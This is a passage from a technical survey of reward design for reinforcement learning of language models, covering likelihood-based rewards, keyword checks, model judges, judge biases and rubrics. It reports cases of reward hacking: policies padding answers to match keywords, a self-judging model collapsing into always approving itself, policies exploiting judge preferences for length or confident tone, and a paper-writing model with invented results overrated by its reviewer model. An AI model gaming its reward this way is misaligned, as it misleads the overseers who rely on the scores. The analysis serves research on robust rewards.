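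If a model gives each token of a 200-token reference a probability of 0.70, the probability of the whole reference is about $10^{-31}$. A reward that small has no practical effect on the policy. GRPO's division by the standard deviation could in principle magnify it, but one rollout would then tend to dominate its group, because small differences in token probability produce large ratios between rewards. For example, raising each token's probability from 0.70 to 0.72 makes the reference about 280 times as probable. The same change adds 5.6 to the log-probability and 0.02 to the mean token probability.

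Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, note that VeriFree avoided the problem by dropping references longer than seven tokens. Their own method uses the mean token probability:

$$r = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|} \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, z, y^*_{<t})$$

The mean of the token probabilities is less sensitive than their product to a single surprising word, such as a synonym the policy would not have chosen. Token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 have a product of 0.006 and a mean of 0.54. Changing the first to 0.05 raises the product fivefold but the mean only to 0.55. When Yu and colleagues used the probability of the whole reference, which is the product, instead of the mean, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science and mathematics problems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%.

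RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference gets with no reasoning and sets negative results to zero. This keeps the policy from earning a reward for references that were easy to guess. The subtraction alone would change nothing within a GRPO group, because it is the same for every rollout. Setting negative results to zero does have an effect, because all reasoning that made the reference less probable then gets the same reward.

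A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.6 over seven benchmarks with RLPR, 52.6 with a rule, 52.0 with a trained verifier and 49.4 with VeriFree. RLPR's leads are small, except over VeriFree, and the tasks have short answers.

RLPR has a weakness with long outputs, such as reviews, that the benchmarks would not reveal. The reward depends on the reasoning and the reference, but not on the policy's own answer. The update still reinforces the whole response, including that answer. This matters little in a mathematics problem, because the reasoning largely determines the answer. In a review, the reasoning could anticipate the human referee's objections while the text that follows is careless, and training would reinforce the careless text.

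### What happens with long references

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared these rewards under the same conditions in February 2026. They trained two models with 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems with short answers, and on proofs and general instructions with long ones. The log-probability reward is

$$R = \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

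Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the reference, and 1 is a perfect score. The Qwen model's results on MATH and on a set of proofs were as follows.

| Training | MATH, most probable answer | MATH, sampled answer | MATH, perplexity | Proofs, perplexity | Proofs, tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 16.6% | 8.92 | 3.27 | 226 |
| Reward for a correct answer | 55.9% | 55.4% | 8.25 | | |
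| Probability (VeriFree) | 56.5% | 53.3% | 5.85 | 3.27 | 225 |
| Mean probability (as in RLPR) | 57.4% | 47.3% | 1.97 | 2.78 | 10 |
| Log-probability | 56.8% | 44.2% | 1.55 | 2.77 | 5 |
| SFT, no reasoning | 18.3% | 12.0% | 1.99 | 2.77 | 5 |

On short answers, all four rewards did about equally well when the model gave its most probable answer, but the log-probability reward did worse than the others when the model sampled its answers. This reward heavily penalizes a policy for giving the right answer almost no chance, so the policy learns to spread its probability over several plausible answers, and sampling then sometimes picks a wrong one.

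The model learned nothing from the probability reward on the proofs, as expected from the arithmetic above. The log-probability reward improved its predictions, but only to the level of SFT, and the model almost stopped reasoning, with only five tokens of formatting left in its reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that, before training, shorter reasoning was associated with a higher log-probability for the reference, which would push the policy to write less. The reasoning shrank at first on MATH and then recovered, but it never recovered on long answers. Penalties that preserved the reasoning made the predictions worse.

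They have no complete explanation. They suggest, among other things, that a long answer gives the model room to do the necessary work internally as it writes. The way the reward is computed on a long reference may also contribute. The policy predicts each token given all the earlier reference tokens, so halfway through a proof it has already seen most of what reasoning could have added.

The test on long answers measured only how well the models predicted the references, which is what SFT trains a model to do, and didn't grade the proofs the models would write. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* graded open-ended outputs and found similar results. RLPR averaged 27.5 against 26.7 for SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, and 36.7 against 36.3 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Longer training may change this. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, an earlier team eventually beat SFT on long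 answers after training for about ten times as long with JEPO, a more elaborate log-probability reward.

*GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) also uses the reference to decide which parts of the reasoning deserve credit. It shows the model the answer, checks which reasoning tokens then become more probable, and gives those tokens a larger share of the advantage. This method averaged 34.0% on seven mathematics and science benchmarks, compared with 31.5% for a plain log-probability reward. More than half of that gain comes from AMC23, a contest with only 40 problems, where the scores correspond to 12 problems solved instead of 8.

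### Rewarding the answer through the reasoning behind it

Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, bring the policy's own answer back into the reward. Their idea is that two answers probably agree if the same reasoning tends to lead to both. For an answer $a$, a reference $a^*$ and $M$ samples of reasoning $s_1,\dots,s_M$ for the same question $q$, the reward is

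$$R(a,a^*) = \frac{\sum_{j} \pi_\theta(a\mid s_j,q)\,\pi_\theta(a^*\mid s_j,q)}{\sum_{j} \pi_\theta(a\mid s_j,q)}$$

This is an average of the reference's probability after each sample of reasoning, with more weight on the samples that make the policy's answer probable. Take their question "Is quantum physics deterministic?", with "No" as the reference, and suppose there are three samples of reasoning with these illustrative probabilities:

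| Answer | After sample 1 | After sample 2 | After sample 3 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (reference) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| "It is not deterministic" | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| "Yes" | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The paraphrase shares no words with the reference but receives the same reward because it follows from the same reasoning. An exact-match comparison would give it a reward of 0.

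Partial credit is less convincing. In one example from Xiao and colleagues, the reference is 14, and the answers 14, 13 and 94 receive rewards of 0.752, 0.313 and 0.00004. They attribute the middle score to the closeness of 13 to 14, but the formula doesn't include numerical distance. A more likely reason is that the reasoning behind 13 contains a small slip and often leads to 14 as well. The reward also fails when the reasoning leaves the answer uncertain. If the reference has a probability of 0.5 after every sample of reasoning, the formula gives 0.5 to every answer, right or wrong.

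An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the new reward on 50,000 non-mathematics questions averaged 52.3 on six benchmarks, compared with 51.8 using a trained verifier, 51.7 using a rule-based reward and 48.4 using VeriFree. Averaging the new reward with the rule-based one raised the score to 52.5.

The method is unlikely to work for long outputs. A 200-token answer is usually far more probable after the reasoning that produced it than after the reasoning in any other sample, so that one sample would get nearly all the weight. The reward would then be close to the raw probability of the reference, which is practically zero.

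### Learning what similarity means

Instead of choosing a formula, a designer can train a model to recognise similar outputs. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, did this with POLAR, the model that scored how closely InternReviewer's reviews resembled human ones. They collected outputs from many language models and trained POLAR to tell whether two outputs for the same prompt came from the same model. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ come from one model and $B_1$ from another, training minimises

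$$-\log \sigma\big(r(p,A_1,A_2)-r(p,A_1,B_1)\big)$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $r$ is POLAR's similarity score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This stage needs no human labels, so it can use a great deal of data. In a second stage, people rank three outputs from best to worst, and POLAR learns to score the best one as more similar to the second than to the third.

The 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR picked the response that humans preferred in 85.5% of creative writing pairs and 81.0% of science and mathematics pairs, compared with 57.9% and 54.8% for leading reward models. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because POLAR needs a reference to produce a score and ordinary reward models do not. Using POLAR as the training reward raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average score on 20 benchmarks from 47.4% to 56.3%.

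Besides quality, two outputs from the same model may share a typical length, frequent use of lists or recurring phrases. POLAR's first training stage rewards it for detecting all of these similarities. The human rankings should make its scores depend more on quality, but a policy may still earn some reward for matching the reference's style.

### Extracting checkable signals from the reference

RLVRR, which a team at Huawei and City University of Hong Kong presented at ICLR 2026 in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, turns each reference into a set of small program checks before training starts. A language model lists the key points that an answer should cover and then picks keywords of one or two words for each point from the reference. The keywords make up about 15% of its text. During training, a program finds the keywords in the rollout and compares their order with the order in the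 reference. For each key point the score is

$$\frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence}}{\text{length of the longer keyword sequence}}$$

where the common subsequence consists of keywords that appear in the same order in both texts, possibly with others in between. The content reward is the average over all key points.

Suppose a reference review contains the sentence "The baseline used a default learning rate and was never tuned", and the keywords are "baseline", "learning rate" and "tuned".

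| Output | Keywords in order | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "The baseline's learning rate was carefully tuned." | baseline, learning rate, tuned | 1.00 |
| "The authors tuned neither the baseline nor its learning rate." | tuned, baseline, learning rate | 0.67 |
| A text that repeats "baseline" six times before the other two | baseline (six times), learning rate, tuned | 0.38 |

The last row shows why the denominator uses the longer sequence. When the team counted only the share of keywords present, the policy wrote very long answers to include as many as possible, and the average score fell from 31.1 to 17.8. The first row shows that RLVRR, like BLEU, can still reward a contradiction. Choosing "never tuned" as a keyword would catch this contradiction, but the correct paraphrase in the second row would then lose credit too.

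The language model also writes short Python functions that test the style of the output, such as its length and its use of headings, and gives each test a weight. The final reward is the average of the content and style scores. The results on five open-ended benchmarks were as follows:

| Training | Examples | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| SFT | 10,000 | 26.7 | 36.3 |
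| SFT | 100,000 | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 10,000 | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| GRPO with RLVRR | 10,000 | 31.1 | 39.8 |

With the same number of examples, RLVRR beat SFT by 4.4 and 3.5 points and the reward model by 2.3 and 2.5. Its lead over SFT with ten times the data was only 0.6 and 1.3 points, though the paper calls it substantial. The largest gains over the reward model came on IFEval and FollowBench, which test whether a response obeys explicit instructions. The gains were 0.8 to 1.6 points on the two benchmarks that compare whole responses with those of another model. Much of RLVRR's advantage may therefore come from the features a program can test.

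Even when the keywords were a random 15% of the words, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 27.0, slightly better than SFT. RLVRR added 0.7% to training time, compared with 8.3% for the reward model. It also combines well with ordinary verifiable rewards. A model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems with answer checks and 5,000 open-ended prompts with RLVRR scored 51.9 on mathematics and 30.7 on open-ended tasks. A model trained on 10,000 mathematics problems scored the same on mathematics but only 22.6 on open-ended tasks.

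### When a good output differs from the reference

All of these rewards assume that an output is better the closer it is to the reference, so they can give a good output a low score. If a manuscript has ten valid criticisms and each reviewer raises four of them at random, two reviews will share only 1.6 criticisms on average, and one pair in fourteen will share none. If one of these reviews is the reference, a reward for covering its points would give the other 0.4 on average, even though every criticism in it is valid.

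Much of this error is random and would cancel out over many papers, like the noise in human ratings. The rest favors common criticisms. If 60% of reviewers ask for more baselines and 10% notice an error in a proof, a policy that raises the first point will match the reference six times as often as one that raises the second. Training would teach the policy to write the typical review, even where the rarer criticism matters more.

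Using several references reduces the problem if the reward accepts a point that appears in any of them. In the example, three reviews would together contain 78% of the valid criticisms on average. RLVRR uses three references, but it looks for the same key points in each, so the extra references mainly allow for different wording. Removing the extra references lowered the average score by only 0.4.

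Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, try to reward diversity directly by adding a bonus to RLPR. Let $r(y^*)$ be the mean token probability of the reference after the policy's reasoning, $r(y)$ the same measure for the answer the policy wrote, and $\Delta$ the amount by which $r(y^*)$ exceeds $r(y)$, or 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

$$0.99\,r(y^*) + 0.01\,\Delta \quad \text{if } \Delta \le r(y^*)/10$$

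and without the second term otherwise. An answer identical to the reference earns no bonus, and one that the policy finds slightly less probable earns a small one. The limit is meant to exclude answers that have strayed too far. But $\Delta$ compares only probabilities, so a wrong answer can earn the bonus if its probability falls in the right range. The bonus is also tiny. When $r(y^*)$ is 0.8, it can't exceed 0.0008, so it can affect the order of rollouts only when their other scores are almost equal.

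Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 9.5 points over RLPR on seven benchmarks of logic, programming and writing. In their control experiment on three of those benchmarks, RLPR averaged 52.8, their training without the bonus 59.2, and their training with it 62.6, so the bonus accounted for only about a third of the gain on these three. On the writing benchmark, however, the whole gain came from the bonus, which raised the score from 67.5, the same as RLPR's, to 70.9.

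They tested diversity with paraphrases of each reference. The trained model assigned these a higher probability than RLPR's model did, so it had become more tolerant of different wording. That would help a reviewer who makes the referee's point in other words, but not one who makes a different point, because 99% of the weight still goes to reasoning that makes the reference probable.

A reward for closeness also gives an output no credit for being better than its reference. In peer review, annotators usually preferred even the reviews of InternReviewer's untrained base model to the human ones, so a policy that moved closer to the human reviews might have become worse by the annotators' standards. *ReviewRL* instead asks a judge whether the new review is better than the reference, so a review can win by raising a point the human referees missed. The reward then depends on whether the judge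 can tell a good point from one that only sounds good.

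## Language models as judges of quality

When no reference captures what makes an output good, a designer can use a language model as a judge. *ReviewRL*, for example, uses one to choose between a new review and a summary of the human reviews. But GRPO requires a numerical reward for every rollout, and each way of converting judgments into numbers has its own drawbacks and typical errors.

### From an opinion to a number

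The usual reward model in RLHF is a *scalar reward model*, which returns a single score for each output. Developers usually fit it to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that converts comparisons between papers into a ranking. If $r(x,A)$ is the score of output $A$ for prompt $x$, the predicted probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

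Suppose the model gives one review a score of 2 and another a score of 1. The difference of 1 gives a predicted probability of 0.73 that a person prefers the first review. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's choice. It is 0.31 if the person chose the first review and 1.31 if they chose the second, so a surprising choice changes the model more. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another. GRPO can use such scores directly because it subtracts the group's mean.

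A scalar reward model takes little compute because it generates no text and processes each rollout once. However, it is trained on a fixed set of outputs, while the policy keeps changing. Pan and colleagues point out that the model must therefore extrapolate to outputs increasingly unlike its training data, and that small changes in wording can alter its scores substantially.

A general-purpose language model can instead score each output from 1 to 10 without any training. These scores are coarse, which adds to GRPO's trouble with small differences. If a judge gives seven of eight rollouts an 8 and the last one a 7, the advantages are +0.38 for the seven and −2.65 for the last. If the judge could as easily have given the last rollout an 8, its large negative advantage is only noise. A single score also doesn't show the reasons behind it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen,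 Han et al., 2026) gives this as one of its arguments for rubrics.

Comparing two outputs avoids having to define what a score such as 8 means, but the verdicts must still be converted into rewards. The designer can compare each rollout with the same baseline, such as a human reference or one member of the group, and give 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The baseline has to be about as good as the rollouts, because if every rollout in a group wins, the rewards are all equal and provide no learning signal for GRPO. If each of eight rollouts has an independent 90% chance of beating the baseline, this happens in 43% of groups.

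The alternative is a tournament among the rollouts. Comparing every pair and counting wins gives a full ranking, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size. A knockout tournament needs far fewer, but half the rollouts lose their first match and remain tied. The costs for a group of $G$ rollouts are as follows:

| Method | Calls per group | Calls for 8 rollouts | Both orders, 8 rollouts |
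|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | $G$ | 8 | |
| Direct score | $G$ | 8 | |
| Comparison with one baseline | $G$ | 8 | 16 |
| Knockout tournament | $G-1$ | 7 | 14 |
| Every pair | $G(G-1)/2$ | 28 | 56 |

The last column matters because some judges favour the output they read first, and others the one they read second. If each rollout is compared with a fixed baseline that always appears in the same position, this bias affects every rollout alike. In a tournament it can decide which output wins, so the judge should see each pair in both orders.

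A *generative reward model* writes reasoning before it gives a score or verdict, which makes each call take longer but doesn't change the number of calls. The judges in *J1*, described below, wrote about 500 tokens per comparison and 300 to 400 per direct score. For eight rollouts, comparing every pair in both orders would take about 28,000 tokens of reasoning, and scoring each rollout once would take about 2,800. In peer review, the judge may also have to read the whole manuscript in every call.

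### Training a judge on verdicts that a program can check

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained judges with the kind of reinforcement learning that works for mathematics. The method needs pairs of responses in which the better one is already known. For 5,000 competition problems, they paired a response that reached the right answer with one that did not. For 17,000 requests from real chatbot users, a language model altered each request and answered the altered version, and they used that answer as the worse response to the original. For example, if a user asks how to grow tomatoes in pots, the worse response might explain how to grow them in a field.

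The judge reads the request and both responses, reasons about them, and names the better one. A correct verdict earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and GRPO reinforces the reasoning along with the verdict. Whitehouse and colleagues showed the judge each pair of responses in both orders. In one version, they gave a reward only if both verdicts were right.

They also trained a judge that scores one response at a time from 0 to 10. They had no correct scores to train it on, so the judge scored two responses separately and earned a reward if the better one got the higher score.

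The chat pairs resemble CriticGPT's planted errors and have a similar weakness. A judge could learn to recognise a response to the wrong question without learning to tell a thoughtful answer from a shallow one.

Whitehouse and colleagues tested this on two large sets of pairs of responses. In one set, people had voted for the response they preferred, and in the other, a program or answer key determined which response was correct. Random guessing would score 50% on either set.

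| Judge | Human preferences | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, untrained as a judge | 56.4% | 54.7% |
| J1, 8B | 60.3% | 59.2% |
| Llama 70B, untrained as a judge | 65.9% | 65.7% |
| J1, 70B | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek's scalar reward model, 27B | 68.3% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0% | 76.5% |

The small judge improved by about four points on each test. The large judge improved by 7.2 points on correctness but only 0.4 points on human preferences, a gain that could be due to chance. A scalar reward model less than half the large judge's size, trained on 237,000 preference pairs, was better at predicting people's choices but much worse at predicting correctness than the large judge.

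This is weak evidence that learning to judge checkable answers improves judgements of taste. More than three quarters of the training pairs came from chat requests, so even the small judge's gain on preferences may have come entirely from those rather than from the mathematics. On the other hand, the larger models may have had little room to improve on preferences, because individual votes contain noise that no judge can predict. All the strong judges in the comparison scored between 65.6% and 68.3% on preferences, while their scores on correctness ranged from 57.6% to 76.5%.

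Whitehouse and colleagues nevertheless conclude from parts of the RewardBench benchmark that J1 beats DeepSeek-R1 on tasks without a checkable answer. On the full benchmark, the large J1 judge scored 93.3% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.6%. But Whitehouse and colleagues had also used RewardBench to choose which version of J1 to report, and DeepSeek-R1 did better on the human votes.

The results on response order are more encouraging. When Whitehouse and colleagues swapped the two responses in the correctness test, the untrained 8B model changed its verdict on 44.1% of pairs. Training on both orders lowered this to 36.8%, and rewarding verdicts only when they were correct in both orders lowered it to 28.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy in either order.

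The judge that scored responses separately can't be affected by their order, though it gave both responses the same score in 9.4% of pairs. When Whitehouse and colleagues required a correct verdict in both orders, it was right on 53.8% of pairs, and the comparing judge on 43.9%. That measure favours separate scores, because random guessing would pass 50% of the time with separate scores and only 25% of the time with two comparisons. If ties were broken at random, the scoring judge would be right 58.5% of the time, about the same as the comparing judge in a single order. The scoring judge would be the better choice for a GRPO group, since it is about as accurate and needs one call per rollout.

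### A critic that learns alongside the policy

J1's judges finish training before they are used to train a policy. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a judge that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, keeps updating while the policy trains. Kimi K2 is both the policy and the critic that judges the policy's outputs.

Moonshot first fine-tuned the model on preference data to act as a critic. During reinforcement learning, the policy generates several responses to an open-ended prompt, and the critic ranks them by comparing pairs, guided by written criteria. The policy also works on prompts with verifiable rewards, and Moonshot uses those rollouts to update the critic continually. This trains the critic on the policy's latest outputs, with evidence of which ones are right, and should help with the extrapolation problem that affects a fixed reward model.

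Moonshot says that learning from verifiable prompts grounds the critic's subjective judgements, and that gains on verifiable tasks improve its judgement on tasks that can't be verified. But it reports no measurement of this transfer in its description of the method. Kimi K2 did well on open-ended tests, winning 65.4% of comparisons with a version of ChatGPT-4o and losing 17.0% on Moonshot's own Chinese benchmark. It also ranked fifth on a public leaderboard based on users' blind votes. These results reflect everything that went into the model, however. To isolate the critic's contribution, Moonshot would have to train a second policy with a critic that had not learned from the verifiable prompts.

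The transfer may also be limited. A critic that has learned which proofs are valid may well get better at spotting bad arguments in a peer review, but the proofs seem less likely to teach it whether an objection is important enough to justify rejecting the paper.

Moonshot expanded its use of model judges in the following generation. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), rules still compute the reward for tasks with verifiable solutions, while generative reward models score general tasks on qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and level of detail. Moonshot also applies these models on top of verified rewards, for example to agents that write code or search for information. The second score is meant to capture differences in usefulness between programs that pass the same tests. To make the judges harder to exploit, Moonshot uses several alternative sets of criteria. The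 report's account of these rewards doesn't include their weights or how often the judges agree with people, so outsiders can copy the general design but can't tell how well it works.

### Weak judges and self-judging

A judge can be useful in training without being very accurate. Cohere's *Soft-SVeRL* showed this with instructions whose requirements a program can check, such as the number of bullet points. It withheld the program's results from training and used them only to test the policy and the judges.

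In one experiment, a judge with 20 billion parameters gave each response a single yes or no. On a sample of responses from the untrained policy, it accepted 47.7% of those that met every requirement according to a checking program, and 33.8% of those that didn't. Training on its verdicts still raised the policy's score on the IFEval benchmark from 73.9% to 80.8%. Its errors must have been varied enough that the small difference between the two acceptance rates could guide the policy. These rates probably understate the judge's quality, because it may have rejected some responses for poor content, which the program did not check.

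Asking for a separate verdict on each requirement raised the score further, to 84.2%. With a stronger judge of 120 billion parameters, a single verdict (85.6%) scored about the same as separate ones (85.0%).

The team then had the policy judge itself, which avoids running a second model. When they used a fixed copy of the untrained policy as the judge, the trained policy scored 73.8% after 200 steps, no better than at the start. When the policy and the judge shared the same parameters and changed together, the score fell to 55.1% after 400 steps. The shared model can earn more reward either by writing better responses or by becoming more likely to answer "yes" as the judge. The team calls the result *always-yes collapse*.

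As a remedy, the model also trains on verdicts with known labels, so that it keeps a standard independent of its own output. It trains too on recent judgements of its own responses where repeated votes mostly agreed, and a penalty discourages "yes" votes on responses that failed overall. With these measures and eight votes per requirement, the policy reached 77.0% after 100 steps. A policy trained with the separate 20-billion-parameter judge reached 82.4% after 200 steps. The runs differ in length, so the gap is only a rough guide, but self-judging was clearly not a full substitute for a better judge.

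Kimi K2 carries a similar risk because it also uses the same model as policy and critic. Ranking responses against one another reduces the risk somewhat, because their order stays the same if the critic becomes more lenient toward all of them by the same amount. Like the labelled verdicts in *Soft-SVeRL*, the prompts with verifiable rewards give the critic evidence beyond its own judgements.

### Biases in current judges

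A judge's consistent preferences, like the predictable errors in human ratings, don't cancel out in training. If a judge picks the longer of two equally good reviews 55% of the time, training pushes towards longer reviews on every paper. Measuring such preferences outside training is therefore useful, though it doesn't show how far a policy will exploit them.

The best-known bias of language model judges was long their sensitivity to the order in which answers are presented, but *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that it had almost disappeared from that year's judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured an average order bias of only 0.020 for three Anthropic models and 0.004 for Kimi K2.5. Stable verdicts can still be wrong. On JudgeBench, a set of hard pairs, the same paper reports agreement with the correct verdicts as kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1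 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.720 for Kimi K2.5, 0.606 for GPT-5.4 and 0.309 for the older GPT-4o. These differences are far larger than order bias could explain. Judges that also take images as input remain less stable, and their sensitivity to order varied widely between models in *MM-JudgeBias* (2026).

The evidence on whether judges favour longer responses appears to conflict. *Reliability without Validity* found a length bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges it tested, but *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found a bias towards longer responses in all five of its 2026 judges. The first result comes from a single set of instructions and one fixed way of measuring length differences, and the paper warns against generalising from it.

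*Judging the Judges* (2026) helps to explain why the method matters. It separates cases where the longer response contains filler from cases where the shorter one has been cut off. All five of its judges preferred the complete response to the shortened one at least 88% of the time, as they should. When the extra length was filler, some judges still favoured the longer response, while others, including Claude Sonnet 4, marked it down. An average over ordinary responses mixes the two cases. The filler test is more relevant to training because adding filler is the easiest way for a policy to lengthen its responses.

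*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines *self-preference* as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives its size as 10–25%, but describes its figures as "reported or expected", so they are a rule of thumb rather than a new measurement. *MM-JudgeBias* found self-preference in judges that handle images. In *Judging the Judges*, judges' preferences between model families varied and did not always favour their own family.

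A judge's general preference for its own work doesn't affect the ranking when a policy judges a group of its own rollouts, because the preference applies to all of them. But it can distort training when the rollouts are compared with a human reference, since the policy can then win by sounding like the judge. Its win rate could rise without its answers getting any better.

Tone can also mislead a judge. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* warns that judges reward a confident, authoritative manner even when the content is wrong, though it gives no figure for this. Kimi K2's criteria partly address the problem by forbidding responses that open with praise for the user or the question and penalising sentences that explain how good the response is. But they also discourage hedges such as "I might be wrong" and favour a single clear answer. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* acknowledges that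 the critic may therefore favour confident responses where caution would be more appropriate. For example, the critic could penalise a peer review that rightly says a proof seems to have a gap but that the referee may have misread it.

Using several judges may not solve these problems, because the judges can share the same weakness. When *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* tested changes of sentiment, the particular prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in whether verdicts changed. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none. A policy that found one of the effective rewrites would therefore get the wrong verdict from most of the panel.

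### When a reviewer's score becomes the target

A model that judges papers can look accurate on human-written papers but be much less reliable on papers written to score well with it. *CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) provides an early test, in which a reviewing model, CycleReviewer, supplied the reward for a paper-writing model, also called CycleResearcher.

CycleReviewer is a 123-billion-parameter language model trained on reviews of 4,189 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. It writes several reviews of each paper, from the harshest to the most favourable, and averages their ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. On held-out papers, its ratings had a mean squared error of 1.43 against the average rating from all but one of the human reviewers. The remaining reviewer's ratings had an error of 2.34 against the same average.

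That comparison favors the model, because an average varies less than one person's rating. With the ICLR 2025 variances given earlier and three other reviewers, a model that gave every paper the conference's average rating would have an error of about 1.2, compared with about 2.7 for a single human reviewer. CycleReviewer's accept-or-reject decisions are better evidence that it can tell papers apart. They were right 74.2% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a human reviewer.

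To train the writer, Weng and colleagues had it write three papers from the reference list of a real paper. CycleReviewer scored all three, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring papers formed a preference pair for training with a method similar to DPO. The researchers then repeated the process with the updated writer. To save time, they had the writer invent its experimental results, so a paper could earn a high reward by persuading CycleReviewer even if its method didn't work.

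| Papers | CycleReviewer's average score | Human reviewers' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted conference papers | 5.69 | 6.4 |
| ICLR 2024 submissions | | 5.5 |
| Preprints | 5.24 | |
| CycleResearcher before reinforcement learning | 5.12 | |
| CycleResearcher after reinforcement learning | 5.36 | |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 |

For the last row, the writer produced 100 papers at a time, and CycleReviewer picked the best. It rated the chosen papers 1.33 points higher than accepted conference papers. Three human experts each read ten papers selected this way. The experts' average score was 1.6 points below the average for accepted ICLR papers and also below the average for all submissions.

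The experts may have been stricter than ICLR's reviewers, and they rated no human-written papers for comparison, so the exact size of the disagreement is uncertain. But greater strictness would have to explain a very large gap, especially since CycleReviewer rated accepted papers more harshly than the original human reviewers did.

Most of the gain in score came from selection. Reinforcement learning raised the average score by 0.24 points, and choosing the best of 100 drafts added another 1.66. Picking the highest score favours good papers, but it also favours papers that the reviewer overrates. If only half of the variation in scores among the drafts reflected real differences in quality, the 1.66-point gain would correspond to an average quality gain of only 0.83. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because it makes whatever the reviewer scores highly more common. Weng and colleagues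 had no human ratings of papers the writer produced before reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether the training made its papers better or worse.

Weng and colleagues recognise that the writer could learn superficial patterns that the reviewer overrates, and propose updating the two models together. For that to help, the reviewer would need new human ratings of the papers the writer had learned to produce. Even then, it would be judging invented results from the text alone and could not check whether anyone had run the experiments.

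## Rubrics as rewards

When a judge gives a review 8 out of 10, the review's length or tone may have swayed the score. A rubric limits the judge to a list of criteria that a person or a language model writes for one prompt.

### From criteria to a number

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, which appeared at ICLR 2026, gave a language model a question and its reference answer and had it write 7 to 20 criteria, with an average of about 7.5. The model labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a mistake to avoid. The labels became weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. During training, a judge sets $c_j = 1$ if the response meets criterion $j$ and $c_j = 0$ if it doesn't. With $k$ criteria and weights $w_j$, the *explicit* reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

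$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Imagine a paper which claims that a compressed model reads chest X-rays as accurately as the original. Some patients appear in both the training and the test data, so the reported accuracy is too high. The paper does test each compression step separately, in a section that a careless reader might miss. A rubric for reviews of this paper could be:

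| | Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | States that some patients appear in both the training and the test data | Essential | 1.0 |
| 2 | Asks for a comparison with an existing compression method | Important | 0.7 |
| 3 | Notes that the accuracy plot has no error bars | Optional | 0.3 |
| 4 | Avoids claiming that the paper never tests the steps separately | Pitfall | 0.9 |

The weights add up to 2.9. If the policy writes four reviews, they might score as follows:

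| Review | Criteria met | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: finds the shared patients and raises nothing else | 1, 4 | 0.66 | +0.73 |
| B: asks for the comparison and the error bars | 2, 3, 4 | 0.66 | +0.73 |
| C: finds the shared patients and asks for the comparison, but makes the false claim | 1, 2 | 0.59 | +0.24 |
| D: only praises the topic | 4 | 0.31 | −1.70 |

A and B tie, although only A found the flaw that undermines the paper. D scores 0.31 for making no false claims. C loses credit for its false claim but still gets a positive advantage, because D lowers the group's mean. Training therefore makes C's false sentence more probable, along with the rest of its response.

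*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) instead gives mistakes negative weights and divides the total by the sum of the positive ones. If the pitfall became "claims that the paper never tests the steps separately", with a weight of −0.9, the four reviews would earn 0.50, 0.50, 0.40 and 0. GRPO would still compute the same advantages, even though this looks stricter on D, because the new rewards are the old ones shifted and rescaled. The choice matters when the designer adds the rubric score to another reward, or leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

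The *implicit* version leaves the arithmetic to the judge:

$$r = f_\phi(x, \hat{y}, d_1, \dots, d_k)$$

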